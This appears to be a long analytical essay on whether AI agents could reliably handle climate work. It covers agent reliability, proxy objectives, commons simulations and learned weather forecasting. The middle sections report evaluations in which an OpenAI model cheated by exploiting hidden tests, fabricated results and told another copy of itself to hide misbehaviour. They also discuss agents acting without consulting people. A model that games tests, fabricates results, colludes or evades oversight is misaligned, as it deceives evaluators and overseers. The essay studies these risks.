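An agent can often recover from a mistake by testing its work and fixing what it broke, but in the constant-rate model, every mistake is fatal. If the agent catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes as they happen, the failure rate stays constant but drops to a tenth of what it was. The 50% horizon then grows from 16 hours to 160, and the 99% horizon from 14 minutes to 2.3 hours.

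The model breaks down when an agent can retry. If a test at the end of the job shows whether the result works, the agent can start again after a failure. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. The overnight programming that impressed Schmidt works this way.

But attempts at the same task are often far from independent. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the mixed third, but if GPT-5 keeps failing the tasks it has always failed, retrying won't get it much past two thirds of the total.

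A falling failure rate could mean that agents recover from mistakes, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. The agents fail early on the hard ones, so the tasks still going after several hours are mostly easy. Ord pointed out this problem in his first paper. The lower k for people is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because METR combined the results of people with different levels of skill.

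### Work that looks more like a job

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with instructions that leave little doubt about what counts as success. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects that professionals had already finished for clients. Reviewers compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a client would accept it. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. That figure is from October 2025 and is too old to show what today's models can do, but it does show that a model can do very well on exam questions and still do poorly at delivering a finished product.

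Newer models do much better on long professional tasks when software or a marking scheme can verify the outcome. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. Gemini's average score is 77.4%, which probably includes credit for partly finished work. If so, the agent completes most of the work on most tasks but still fails more than half of them. Partly finished work may be of little use to a client who needs, for example, a complete set of accounts.

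Research is harder to mark, because choosing the question is part of the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements on 20 November, includes some tasks of this kind. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some other capabilities were still improving exponentially.

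Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents shows the agents completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest. He says the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of the chart predicts. He attributes the gap to benchmarks, which leave out messy work because their designers need tasks that a program can score.

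This evidence is valuable because it comes from work that people actually wanted done. But employees choose which jobs to give an agent, and if they hand over harder ones as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat. A fixed benchmark avoids that problem but is less like real work.

### Will reliability catch up?

Optimists can reasonably reply that objections like these have kept going out of date. METR's 50% horizon went from 59 minutes to at least 16 hours in little more than a year. The conclusion that agents couldn't do a day's programming was correct in early 2025 but out of date about a year later. GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

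Reliability may also have been improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. It found that the 80% horizon was doubling about as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

If they do, high reliability will come with time. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs about six doublings to reach today's 50% horizon. That takes three and a half years at the seven months per doubling that METR first measured, or two years at the more recent pace of four months. With k at 0.6, the gap is about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years at the faster pace. So an agent that can do a 16-hour task half the time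 today might be able to do it 99% of the time before 2030. This assumes that the trend continues and applies to the kind of work in question.

AI may also speed up its own improvement. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It saw nothing likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that judgement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers cannot verify much of this.

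Rabanser and his co-authors accept that they could be wrong, since agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if reliability kept rising at a constant rate. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also accept that a sufficiently accurate agent wouldn't need a separate reliability test, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work requires accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999%, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

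I think the optimists are probably right about software, where falling failure rates and better error correction could greatly improve agents within a few years. It is less clear that this will carry over to other work. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training program rewards the ones that succeed. Newsroom America notes that this works well for code and mathematics, because software can check the answers, but is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Even METR's finding about Anthropic rests on tasks that are easy to verify, which METR says may exaggerate the improvement.

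### Where climate work lacks quick feedback

Some climate work provides feedback nearly as good as programming does. A model that forecasts electricity demand can be checked against actual demand every day, so its developers soon know whether a new version is better. Even in this kind of work, extreme events such as record floods are too rare to give much feedback.

Materials research is slower, because a laboratory still has to make and test each new battery or cement. Engineers can speed up the ageing of cement, but they can then only estimate how well a bridge will withstand decades of frost and salt. A slow leak from underground carbon dioxide storage could also take many years to show up.

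On a long project, a mistake can go unnoticed while later work is built on it. Suppose an agent misjudges how a rock formation will hold gas, then uses that judgment to choose the site, design the wells and plan the pipeline. Even if it does each later step well, the company may have already paid for the wells by the time monitoring data reveals the mistake. The agent could correct its plan quickly, but someone would have to drill again. The simple model in which one mistake ruins everything is too pessimistic for a programming agent that can rerun its tests, but it is closer to the truth here.

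People can shorten the wait by putting a check at each stage. The company could have geologists examine the rock data before anyone designs a well, and drill one test well before ordering a pipeline. The agent would then do several short jobs that each end in a result, which is the kind of work agents do best. The checks sacrifice some of the speed that made the agent attractive. They also depend on people knowing where dangerous mistakes are likely, which is easier on a familiar kind of project than a new one.

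National policy is the hardest kind of work to evaluate. Suppose an agent designs a carbon tax and emissions fall by 8% over the next five years. Some of that might be due to the tax, and some to a recession, a mild winter or cheaper solar panels. Economists can estimate the tax's share by comparing the country with others, but they can't observe what would have happened there without it. There is also no agreed test of whether the tax is fair.

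A government also can't measure reliability here the way Rabanser and colleagues did, by running each task five times and counting how often the result changed. It can run an agent five times and compare the tax plans, and it would learn something if they contradicted one another. But five similar plans could all contain the same mistake, and the government can only put one of them into law.

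## Can a goal such as fixing the climate be stated for a machine?

Even if engineers made an agent reliable enough to always achieve exactly the goal people gave it, somebody would still have to write that goal down. "Fix the climate" is too vague, because it doesn't specify how much warming is acceptable, who pays, or what the agent has to leave alone. Human planners ran into the same difficulty half a century ago.

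### Wicked problems

The design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber described the difficulty in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called a problem "tame" if everyone agrees on the question and can recognise the answer, as in solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves. They called most questions of public policy "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. Five of the ten properties they listed for wicked problems bear directly on climate policy.

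Nobody can state a wicked problem such as climate change definitively, because the way people describe it depends on the solution they have in mind. Someone who thinks of it as too much carbon dioxide in the air will be drawn to carbon removal. Someone who thinks of it as rich countries using up poor countries' share of the carbon budget will want compensation, and a mayor who thinks of it as a threat to the harbour will want a sea wall. All of these descriptions are accurate, but a machine given only one of them has no reason to pursue the solutions that the others suggest.

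Wicked problems also have no stopping point. A chess player knows when the game is over, whereas a planner usually stops because money or patience has run out. Climate policy comes closer than most to having an end, since net zero is a definite, measurable point. But after reaching it, governments would still have to decide whether to go on removing carbon dioxide to cool the planet, and by how much.

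A climate solution can't be tested immediately or conclusively, because it keeps having new consequences. A forest that a company plants to absorb carbon may look like a success for thirty years and then burn down, so the project's score can depend on the date the assessor picks.

Rittel and Webber were most worried that planners can't experiment harmlessly. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then take it away. A hydroelectric dam likewise floods the valley even if building it was a mistake. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere is an extreme case. A small trial would reveal little about its effect on the monsoon, and if countries sprayed for decades and then suddenly stopped, the warming the spraying had masked would return within years.

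Finally, nobody has a complete list of the permitted means, whereas the rules of chess define every legal move. The law forbids some ways of cutting emissions, but people would refuse many others that no parliament has had a reason to ban. Human officials rarely think of these or would be ashamed to suggest them, so the lack of a complete list matters more for a machine than it did for the planners of 1973.

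Rittel and Webber distinguished too sharply between tame and wicked problems. Some policies can be tried out first. Stockholm ran a congestion charge for seven months in 2006, ended it, held a referendum, and brought it back the following year. Climate change also includes many tame problems, such as making a battery that stores more energy per kilogram. The difficulty is in choosing which of them to solve, in what order and at whose expense.

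### Getting what you asked for

People usually give an optimising machine a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air looks like a good proxy for a healthy climate, because scientists have measured it continuously since 1958 and few people dispute the readings.

In the New York Times, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) imagined a superintelligent climate control system given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and asked what would happen if it "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". The system would be doing its job without malice or malfunction, because its goal, a proxy for fixing the climate, doesn't include keeping people alive. In an Inverse article about a radio interview with Russell, Wells quotes him as saying that a machine with the wrong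 objective becomes "in effect, an enemy of the human race".

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works for Go, where winning is all that anyone wants from the program. He thinks there is very little chance that people can specify their real-world objectives completely and correctly. He compares the problem to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two.

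Governments already struggle to state climate goals without leaving loopholes. If a treaty counts only the emissions inside a country's borders, the country can meet its target by closing its steelworks and importing the steel. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose incentives are different. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the poorly defined objectives of AI systems as a case of this problem. With human agents, the damage is often limited because they are slow, they share most of their principal's values, and people who are harmed, such as those in the steel town, complain. An AI that was better at optimising would find the gap in the treaty sooner and exploit it more fully.

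### When an incomplete goal makes people worse off

Every goal leaves something out, and most of the time no disaster follows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it does. Their model has a human who wants to improve the world and a robot that does the work:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes, such as food or clean air. The human's utility U rises with every one of them.
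- Resources are limited, which the model expresses as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on any state s. Once the resources are in full use, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. It has no other connection to what the human wants, and it keeps improving the proxy until no further improvement is possible.

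If this process settles down, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its floor. This is because if the proxy didn't count clean air and some were still left above the floor, the robot could use up a little of it to produce something the proxy does count, so the process wouldn't have settled yet.

Pushing the omitted attributes to their floors may not matter if the floors are high. The main theorem covers the case where they are low. Whichever incomplete proxy the human chose, the robot will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell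 also prove the converse, that if the first condition fails, a robot could pursue some incomplete proxy for ever without the human's utility staying low.

Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds when each extra unit of a good adds less and less utility relative to its cost, until it adds next to nothing. This is true of most things people value, so the condition is fairly ordinary.

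The paper's example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the ranking system to maximise only the first two. Utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

A smaller example with climate policy shows why the good start is deceptive. Suppose people care about emissions cuts, food and access to energy. Their welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good helps less than the one before. They start with two units of each. An optimiser then gets nine units to distribute freely, and its objective counts only emissions cuts.

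| Stage | Emissions cuts | Food | Energy access | Optimiser's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Spends the three spare units | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5.06 |
| Halves food and energy | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4.65 |
| Halves them again | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 4.24 |
| Finishes | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3.00 |
| *Even split, for comparison* | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |

The optimiser's score rises at every stage. Welfare also rises at first, and anyone who reviewed the project after the three spare units were gone would be pleased with it. By the fourth row welfare is back at its starting level, and by the end people are worse off than if they had done nothing.

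The floors make a large difference here. If the law guaranteed one unit each of food and energy, the same crude optimiser would have to stop at 7, 1, 1, which is better than doing nothing. But if lawmakers protected food and forgot energy, the optimiser would go to 8, 1, 0 and welfare would drop to 3.83.

The toy version is milder than the theorem because nothing in it can fall below zero, so welfare never drops under 3.00. Both also assume a robot that never stops. The theorem doesn't specify when the harm occurs, and a system that pursues an incomplete goal with limited time and resources may do only good. This supports bounded deployment more than it supports narrow models as such, because a narrow model with an incomplete goal and no such limits would behave just like the optimiser in the table.

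### But language models know what people mean

If asked to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, any current chatbot will write about solar power, forests and carbon removal, and won't suggest killing everyone. Critics of Russell have long found his examples hard to take seriously for roughly this reason. They argue that a machine that can't see the objection to human extinction can hardly be called intelligent.

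The reply is a good one, and it challenges the theorem's assumption that the robot has no information about people's wishes except the proxy. A language model has learned from writing in which people constantly reveal what they care about, so it can infer that food and energy access matter without being told. For requests typed into a chat window, the picture of AI as an optimiser that takes its goal literally is out of date.

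A model still has to guess what people want, though. It doesn't need to be told that they want to live, but it is harder to guess whether they would accept a wind farm on a particular hill or a 5% rise in the price of bread. The people most affected by climate policy include subsistence farmers, who have probably written very little of the text that models learn from.

A second difficulty is that the user's request isn't the only goal involved. Reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, and a score is a proxy too. A model can understand what the user wants and still have learned habits that raise scores in other ways.

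The best current evidence comes from METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same standard software. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

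The cheating was so common that METR couldn't settle on a result. It published three:

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from what is counted as doing the task. Discarding the attempts doesn't help much, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

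OpenAI admitted in its own documentation, quoted by R&D World, that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. A fabricated result would be serious in the search for a better cement, because a laboratory might spend a year following it up.

These results are limited evidence, and nothing in them resembles Russell's climate machine. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so better instructions might remove some of the cheating. The tests are software tasks with hidden scoring programs, where cheating is more likely than in most jobs. OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

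These cases do weaken the claim that understanding is enough. A model that can break into a hidden test suite could very likely work out that the testers would object. The argument from language models shows only that a model can know a limit, not that it will keep to it. Scores used in climate work can be gamed too. If an agent managed a gas field and its owner scored it on methane leaks seen by satellite, it could raise its score by repairing the leaks or by venting gas when no satellite was overhead.

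### Sharing a lake

Climate change also involves many parties with separate goals. Even if every government had an agent that served it faithfully, the agents might together damage the atmosphere, much as their governments are doing now. Several groups of researchers have tested this in simulations.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) presents an early example, GovSim. In one of its scenarios, five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and can then talk to each other, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. Each agent can therefore take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 tonnes and grows back to 80. The next month it falls to 20 and grows back to 40, which is less than the 60 tonnes the agents would take in the third month. Two other scenarios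 replace the lake with a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake. Only the most capable ever kept fish in it for the full year, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers attributed this largely to the agents' failure to think through how their own catch would affect the group over time. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when a prompt made each one consider what would happen if everybody fished as it did.

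The survival rates come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would behave. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) casts some doubt on whether poor foresight was the whole problem, and so on whether better models would solve it. Models played a public goods game, in which each player can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone or keep its money and live off the others' payments. Players could also choose whether to join a group that allowed punishment. Some conventional models kept cooperating at high levels, but OpenAI's o1 reasoning models did much worse.

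Keeping your money is the textbook answer if your goal is to maximise your own winnings over a single round, so the o1 models' reasoning isn't necessarily defective. They may only have taken the game's score more literally, which is the proxy problem again. An agent that negotiates for a country will need to be told whether to get the best deal it can or help the talks succeed, and the two instructions could produce very different treaties.

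Researchers who simulate climate policy more realistically have to settle that question in advance. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues built RICE-N by adding negotiation and trade to an established economic model of the climate. Each region is an agent that uses reinforcement learning to choose how much to save, trade and cut its emissions. The agents maximise the value of their own region's consumption. Warming affects that value only through the economic damage it does, so losing something that people would mourn but never pay for, such as a species of frog, doesn't change the outcome. A researcher can use such a model to compare rules for negotiating, but would be unwise to assume that its best treaty is the best one for people.

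None of these agents has to win an election or placate a coal region. The experiments can reveal ways cooperation fails, but success in them would be weak evidence that AI could manage real climate cooperation.

### Leaving the goal open

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed goals. Instead, a machine would have to serve people's preferences but start out uncertain about what they are, and learn from what people say, choose and refuse. He and his colleagues study this with assistance games, in which a human knows what counts as success and a robot has to achieve it without knowing what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and updates these probabilities as the game goes on.

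An agent that is uncertain what people value has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose it is considering a dam and assigns a 70% chance that people value the dam at +10 and a 30% chance that they value it at −15, perhaps because of a village in the valley. If it builds without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If it asks first, and people veto the dam whenever it is bad, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. An agent that was certain the dam was good would expect to gain nothing by asking.

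However, this depends on people judging correctly. If they give the right answer with probability r, asking is worth 7r − 4.5(1 − r), which is less than 2.5 when r is below about 61%. People may not be right that often when the effects of a decision take decades to appear. An agent that estimated r to be below 61% would have a reason to act without asking them.

Russell acknowledges other gaps. People's behaviour is a poor guide to their preferences, because they make mistakes. A machine that assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational would infer that the player wanted to lose, and one that observed people burning coal might infer that they wanted a warmer climate. People also disagree, so the machine needs some way to weigh one person's interests against another's, and economists and philosophers have long argued about how to do that. Preferences also change, and Russell asks whether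 a machine should serve a person's preferences in 2022 or the same person's preferences in 2035. This problem is harder for climate policy, because many of the people affected haven't been born. Worse, the machine could make its task easier by gradually changing what people want.

A less ambitious approach keeps the fixed goal but restricts the side effects. In the earlier example, an optimiser that had to leave food and energy access at two units each would stop at 5, 2, 2. Welfare would be 5.06, which is 86% of the possible gain, even though the goal still covers only emissions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that gains in the proxy are real gains whenever the robot leaves everything else unchanged. They admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. It is harder still for climate policy, where side effects are often intended and closing the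 coal industry would inevitably change coal towns.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other works that propose limiting a system's optimisation power to reduce the risk from a badly specified goal. In the table, that would mean stopping at the second row, but only someone who already knew the true welfare function would know to stop there.

Governments mostly rely on staged targets. Britain, for example, sets a legal limit on its emissions for each five-year period, so Parliament never has to set out the whole path at once. Staged targets also suit AI systems, because people can review the results at each stage and correct the goal. But a system can meet an early target in a way that makes a later one harder. Replacing old coal plants with new gas plants is a quick way to reach a 2030 target, but the owners will then expect to run the gas plants until 2060.

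Letting people revise the proxy is the remedy with the strongest mathematical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process ends at the best possible state if the human can keep changing the proxy and each step changes only the attributes that the current proxy mentions. In the small example, a person who saw 5, 2, 2 could tell the optimiser to balance emissions cuts against food and leave energy alone, which gives 3.5, 3.5, 2 and a welfare of 5.16. Balancing food against energy next gives 3.5, 2.75, 2.75 and a welfare of 5.19, and further rounds approach the even split.

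The guarantee has conditions, and most of them are hard to meet in climate policy. The person has to know which goods people currently need most, which the original goal left out. The system must not destroy a lot of one thing for a tiny gain in another. If it might, the only safe option in the model is to switch it off immediately. The system also has to change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, but a government may take five years to notice that a policy has failed and another five to repeal it.

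Finally, the system mustn't get in the way of the revision. According to METR's report, the incidents that OpenAI shared with it included worrying attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI caught and reported such incidents, but says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to evade the monitoring.

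Russell allows fixed goals where people can state everything relevant within the machine's scope of action. Battery design could qualify, because engineers who forgot to set a limit on fire risk would discover the omission in the laboratory before anyone built a factory. A national climate plan doesn't qualify. Even an agent designed to treat its goal as uncertain would need somebody with the right to answer its questions.

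## What task-specific AI has achieved for the climate, and where it fails

Task-specific AI has its best record in weather forecasting, which is about as far from a wicked problem as climate work gets. Developers also report useful gains in aviation, heating and materials research, but outsiders have audited few of them to see whether they cut emissions.

### How a learned forecaster works

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, then uses a supercomputer to solve equations for how air, heat and moisture will move. A learned forecaster replaces the equations with a neural network. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds. Its learned system, AIFS, works roughly like this:

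1. The training data come mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. ECMWF uses the years 1979 to 2022.
2. The network receives the weather at two moments six hours apart and outputs the weather six hours later.
3. The training program scores the gap between this output and ERA5, and adjusts the network's weights. It does this 300,000 times.
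4. Engineers then train the network for another 7,900 steps on recent data from ECMWF's daily operations, because that is what it will receive in use.
5. To make a forecast, the network starts from today's weather and takes each output as its next input. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

Physics-based models still produce the estimate of today's weather. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) points out that learned forecasters mostly depend on ERA5 and on the analyses that ECMWF's physics-based system, the IFS, produces every day. So the success of AIFS is no reason to switch off the IFS, and ECMWF (2026) says it aims to combine the two rather than replace physics.

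### Accuracy and cost

AIFS went into daily operation on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) claimed that it outperformed the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The energy figure excludes training the network and running the physics model that supplies the starting point. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors were 5% to 15% lower than those of the IFS for most variables in the medium range (up to about two weeks ahead).

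Other agencies have followed. The American weather agency NOAA put its own learned model into operation in December 2025 and says the model needs 0.3% of the computing that its physics-based model uses for a forecast. In summer 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, based partly on learned models. Such forecasts help people cope with the climate but don't reduce emissions.

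ECMWF and NOAA are assessing their own products. For an outside check, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, used forecasts of land temperatures throughout 2022. They compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or so slightly different forecasts that together show how uncertain the outlook is. Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is lower for better forecasts:

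CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

Here x and x′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, and y is the temperature that occurred. The first part penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome, and the second rewards spread among them. If the temperature reaches 40°C, an ensemble with one forecast of 38°C and one of 42°C scores 2 − 1 = 1, while a single forecast of 38°C scores 2.

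In forecasts three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than the raw IFS ensemble, and WeatherGen, the operational version of Google's GenCast, scored 17% better. However, weather services usually correct a physics model's known biases before publishing its forecasts, and one standard correction improved the IFS score by 14%. By my arithmetic, WeatherNext 2 is about 13% better than the corrected forecasts, and WeatherGen is only about 3% better.

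Machine learning studies in physics often compare new methods with weak baselines. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed research on fluids and similar problems in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2024. Of the 76 articles they found that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared against a weak version of it. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.01% and one second to reach 1%. A network that reaches 1% in half a second is 200 times faster than the first run but only twice as fast as the second, which is the fair comparison because the errors match. Learned weather models have passed a much harder test, because they were compared with the IFS, which meteorologists have spent decades improving.

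### Record heat and stronger storms

Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model predicts the weather that kills people. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models still predicted record-breaking temperatures and winds better than machine-learning models, which underestimated record heat in particular.

Wessel and colleagues think much of this result comes from how Zhang's team made the comparison. Developers trained most of the learned models in such studies to give a single forecast that minimises squared error. Suppose tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so the network doesn't predict a record. A single run of a physics model produces one possible outcome, perhaps 42°C, so it sometimes predicts the record correctly. The physics model isn't necessarily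 the better forecaster, because its 42°C is one possible outcome and the network's 39°C is the average of both.

When both models were run as ensembles, the result reversed. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures in 2022 were higher than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The corrected IFS ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it predicted records roughly 40% more often than they happened.

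The size of the learned models' advantage depends on which data the forecasts are judged against. Wessel's team mainly used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, on which engineers had fine-tuned the learned models. ERA5 and those estimates each contained more than 600,000 record-breaking cases for 2022, but only about 317,000 appeared in both. Judged against ERA5, the learned models no longer led consistently. Judged against observations from 5,778 weather stations, they did lead, but they still missed about half of the records, while the IFS missed 62% to 63%. The study also covers only one year and one variable.

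These were local records for a particular month and hour. A record for Brussels might be an ordinary afternoon in Madrid, and the network may have learned from many of those. Weather beyond anything in the training data is a harder test. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) calls such plausible but unobserved extremes "gray swans".

In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, a learned weather model from Nvidia, could forecast gray swans, extreme events absent from its training data. They removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above from the data, retrained the model, and tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. It couldn't forecast them accurately. It was as good at ordinary weather as the version trained on everything, so the failure didn't show in its average scores. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model showed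 some skill at forecasting strong storms there.

The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 fits the same pattern. It was about twice the heaviest rainfall in the training data for that region, but GraphCast, an earlier Google model, forecast it eight days ahead. Researchers who studied the forecast concluded that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere, and found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker ones. Learned models seem fairly good at applying patterns from one region to another, but much worse at forecasting events stronger than any in their training data.

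Newer AI models forecast where a cyclone will go better than how strong it will be. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), from the insurer AXA and the French institute Inria, tested several models on 178 storms in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds, while the IFS came closer. An evacuation planner using FGN would know more accurately where a storm was heading but might underestimate the damage.

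Training contributes to this. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) notes that developers score global models on the whole atmosphere rather than on local extremes. Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in global simulations, so a network could get every cyclone's peak wind wrong with little effect on its score. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone intensity, and the models retain some of this bias even after further training on better data. One remedy is to train on strong storms simulated by detailed physics models, which again makes the learned model depend on physics.

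### Why the past is a poor guide to a warmer climate

Suppose summer temperatures in a city follow a bell curve, and warming raises the average by one standard deviation. Days at least three standard deviations above the old average used to occur about once in 740 days, and now occur about once in 44, or 17 times as often. Data from the old climate include very few such days, so a network trained on them is likely to be least accurate on extreme heat just as it starts to matter more.

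Short-range forecasts are partly protected from the effects of a changing climate because today's measurements already include the warming so far. The network only has to predict the next few days, and engineers can retrain it on recent years. A projection for 2070 lacks these protections, since there are no measurements from 2070 to train on and nobody can check the result for decades. Physics-based climate models also contain approximations that scientists have tuned to past observations, but they use physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that will still hold in 2070.

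A network can receive unfamiliar data even without climate change. After a good start, AIFS began to produce "Rain Pox", ECMWF's (2026) name for blobs of impossible rainfall far from any real weather system. One cause was ECMWF's own upgrade of the IFS, which changed the soil moisture figures that AIFS receives. Before the next upgrade, engineers trained AIFS on a prototype of the new data. According to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, this clearly worked better than leaving AIFS as it was, although some temperature forecasts became worse than under the old arrangement. Anyone who runs a learned model in a flood defence or on a power grid would have to plan for similar changes in its input data whenever somebody replaces a sensor.

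### Contrails

Aircraft leave contrails, long thin clouds of ice, when they fly through cold, humid air. Many vanish quickly, but the ones that spread can trap heat, especially at night. They may be the largest part of aviation's warming effect apart from carbon dioxide. Pilots can often avoid them by slightly changing height or route, if someone can predict where they will form.

*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. A Google model trained on satellite images used ECMWF's weather forecasts to estimate the chance that a visible contrail would form at each point. To the cost of fuel and delays, the airline's planning software added $50 for each tonne of expected warming, expressed as carbon dioxide. An ordinary path-finding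 program then looked for the cheapest route, and a dispatcher decided whether to use it.

Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each of up to 28 city pairs to the treatment or control group. They counted only flights forecast to cause at least 10 tonnes of warming. In the control group, 1,172 such flights went ahead as usual.

| Flights in the treatment group | Number | Reduction in visible contrails | 95% confidence interval |
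|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible flights | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2% to 20% |
| Dispatcher released the contrail plan | 190 | 29.5% | 10% to 46% |
| Crew also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% | 47% to 75% |

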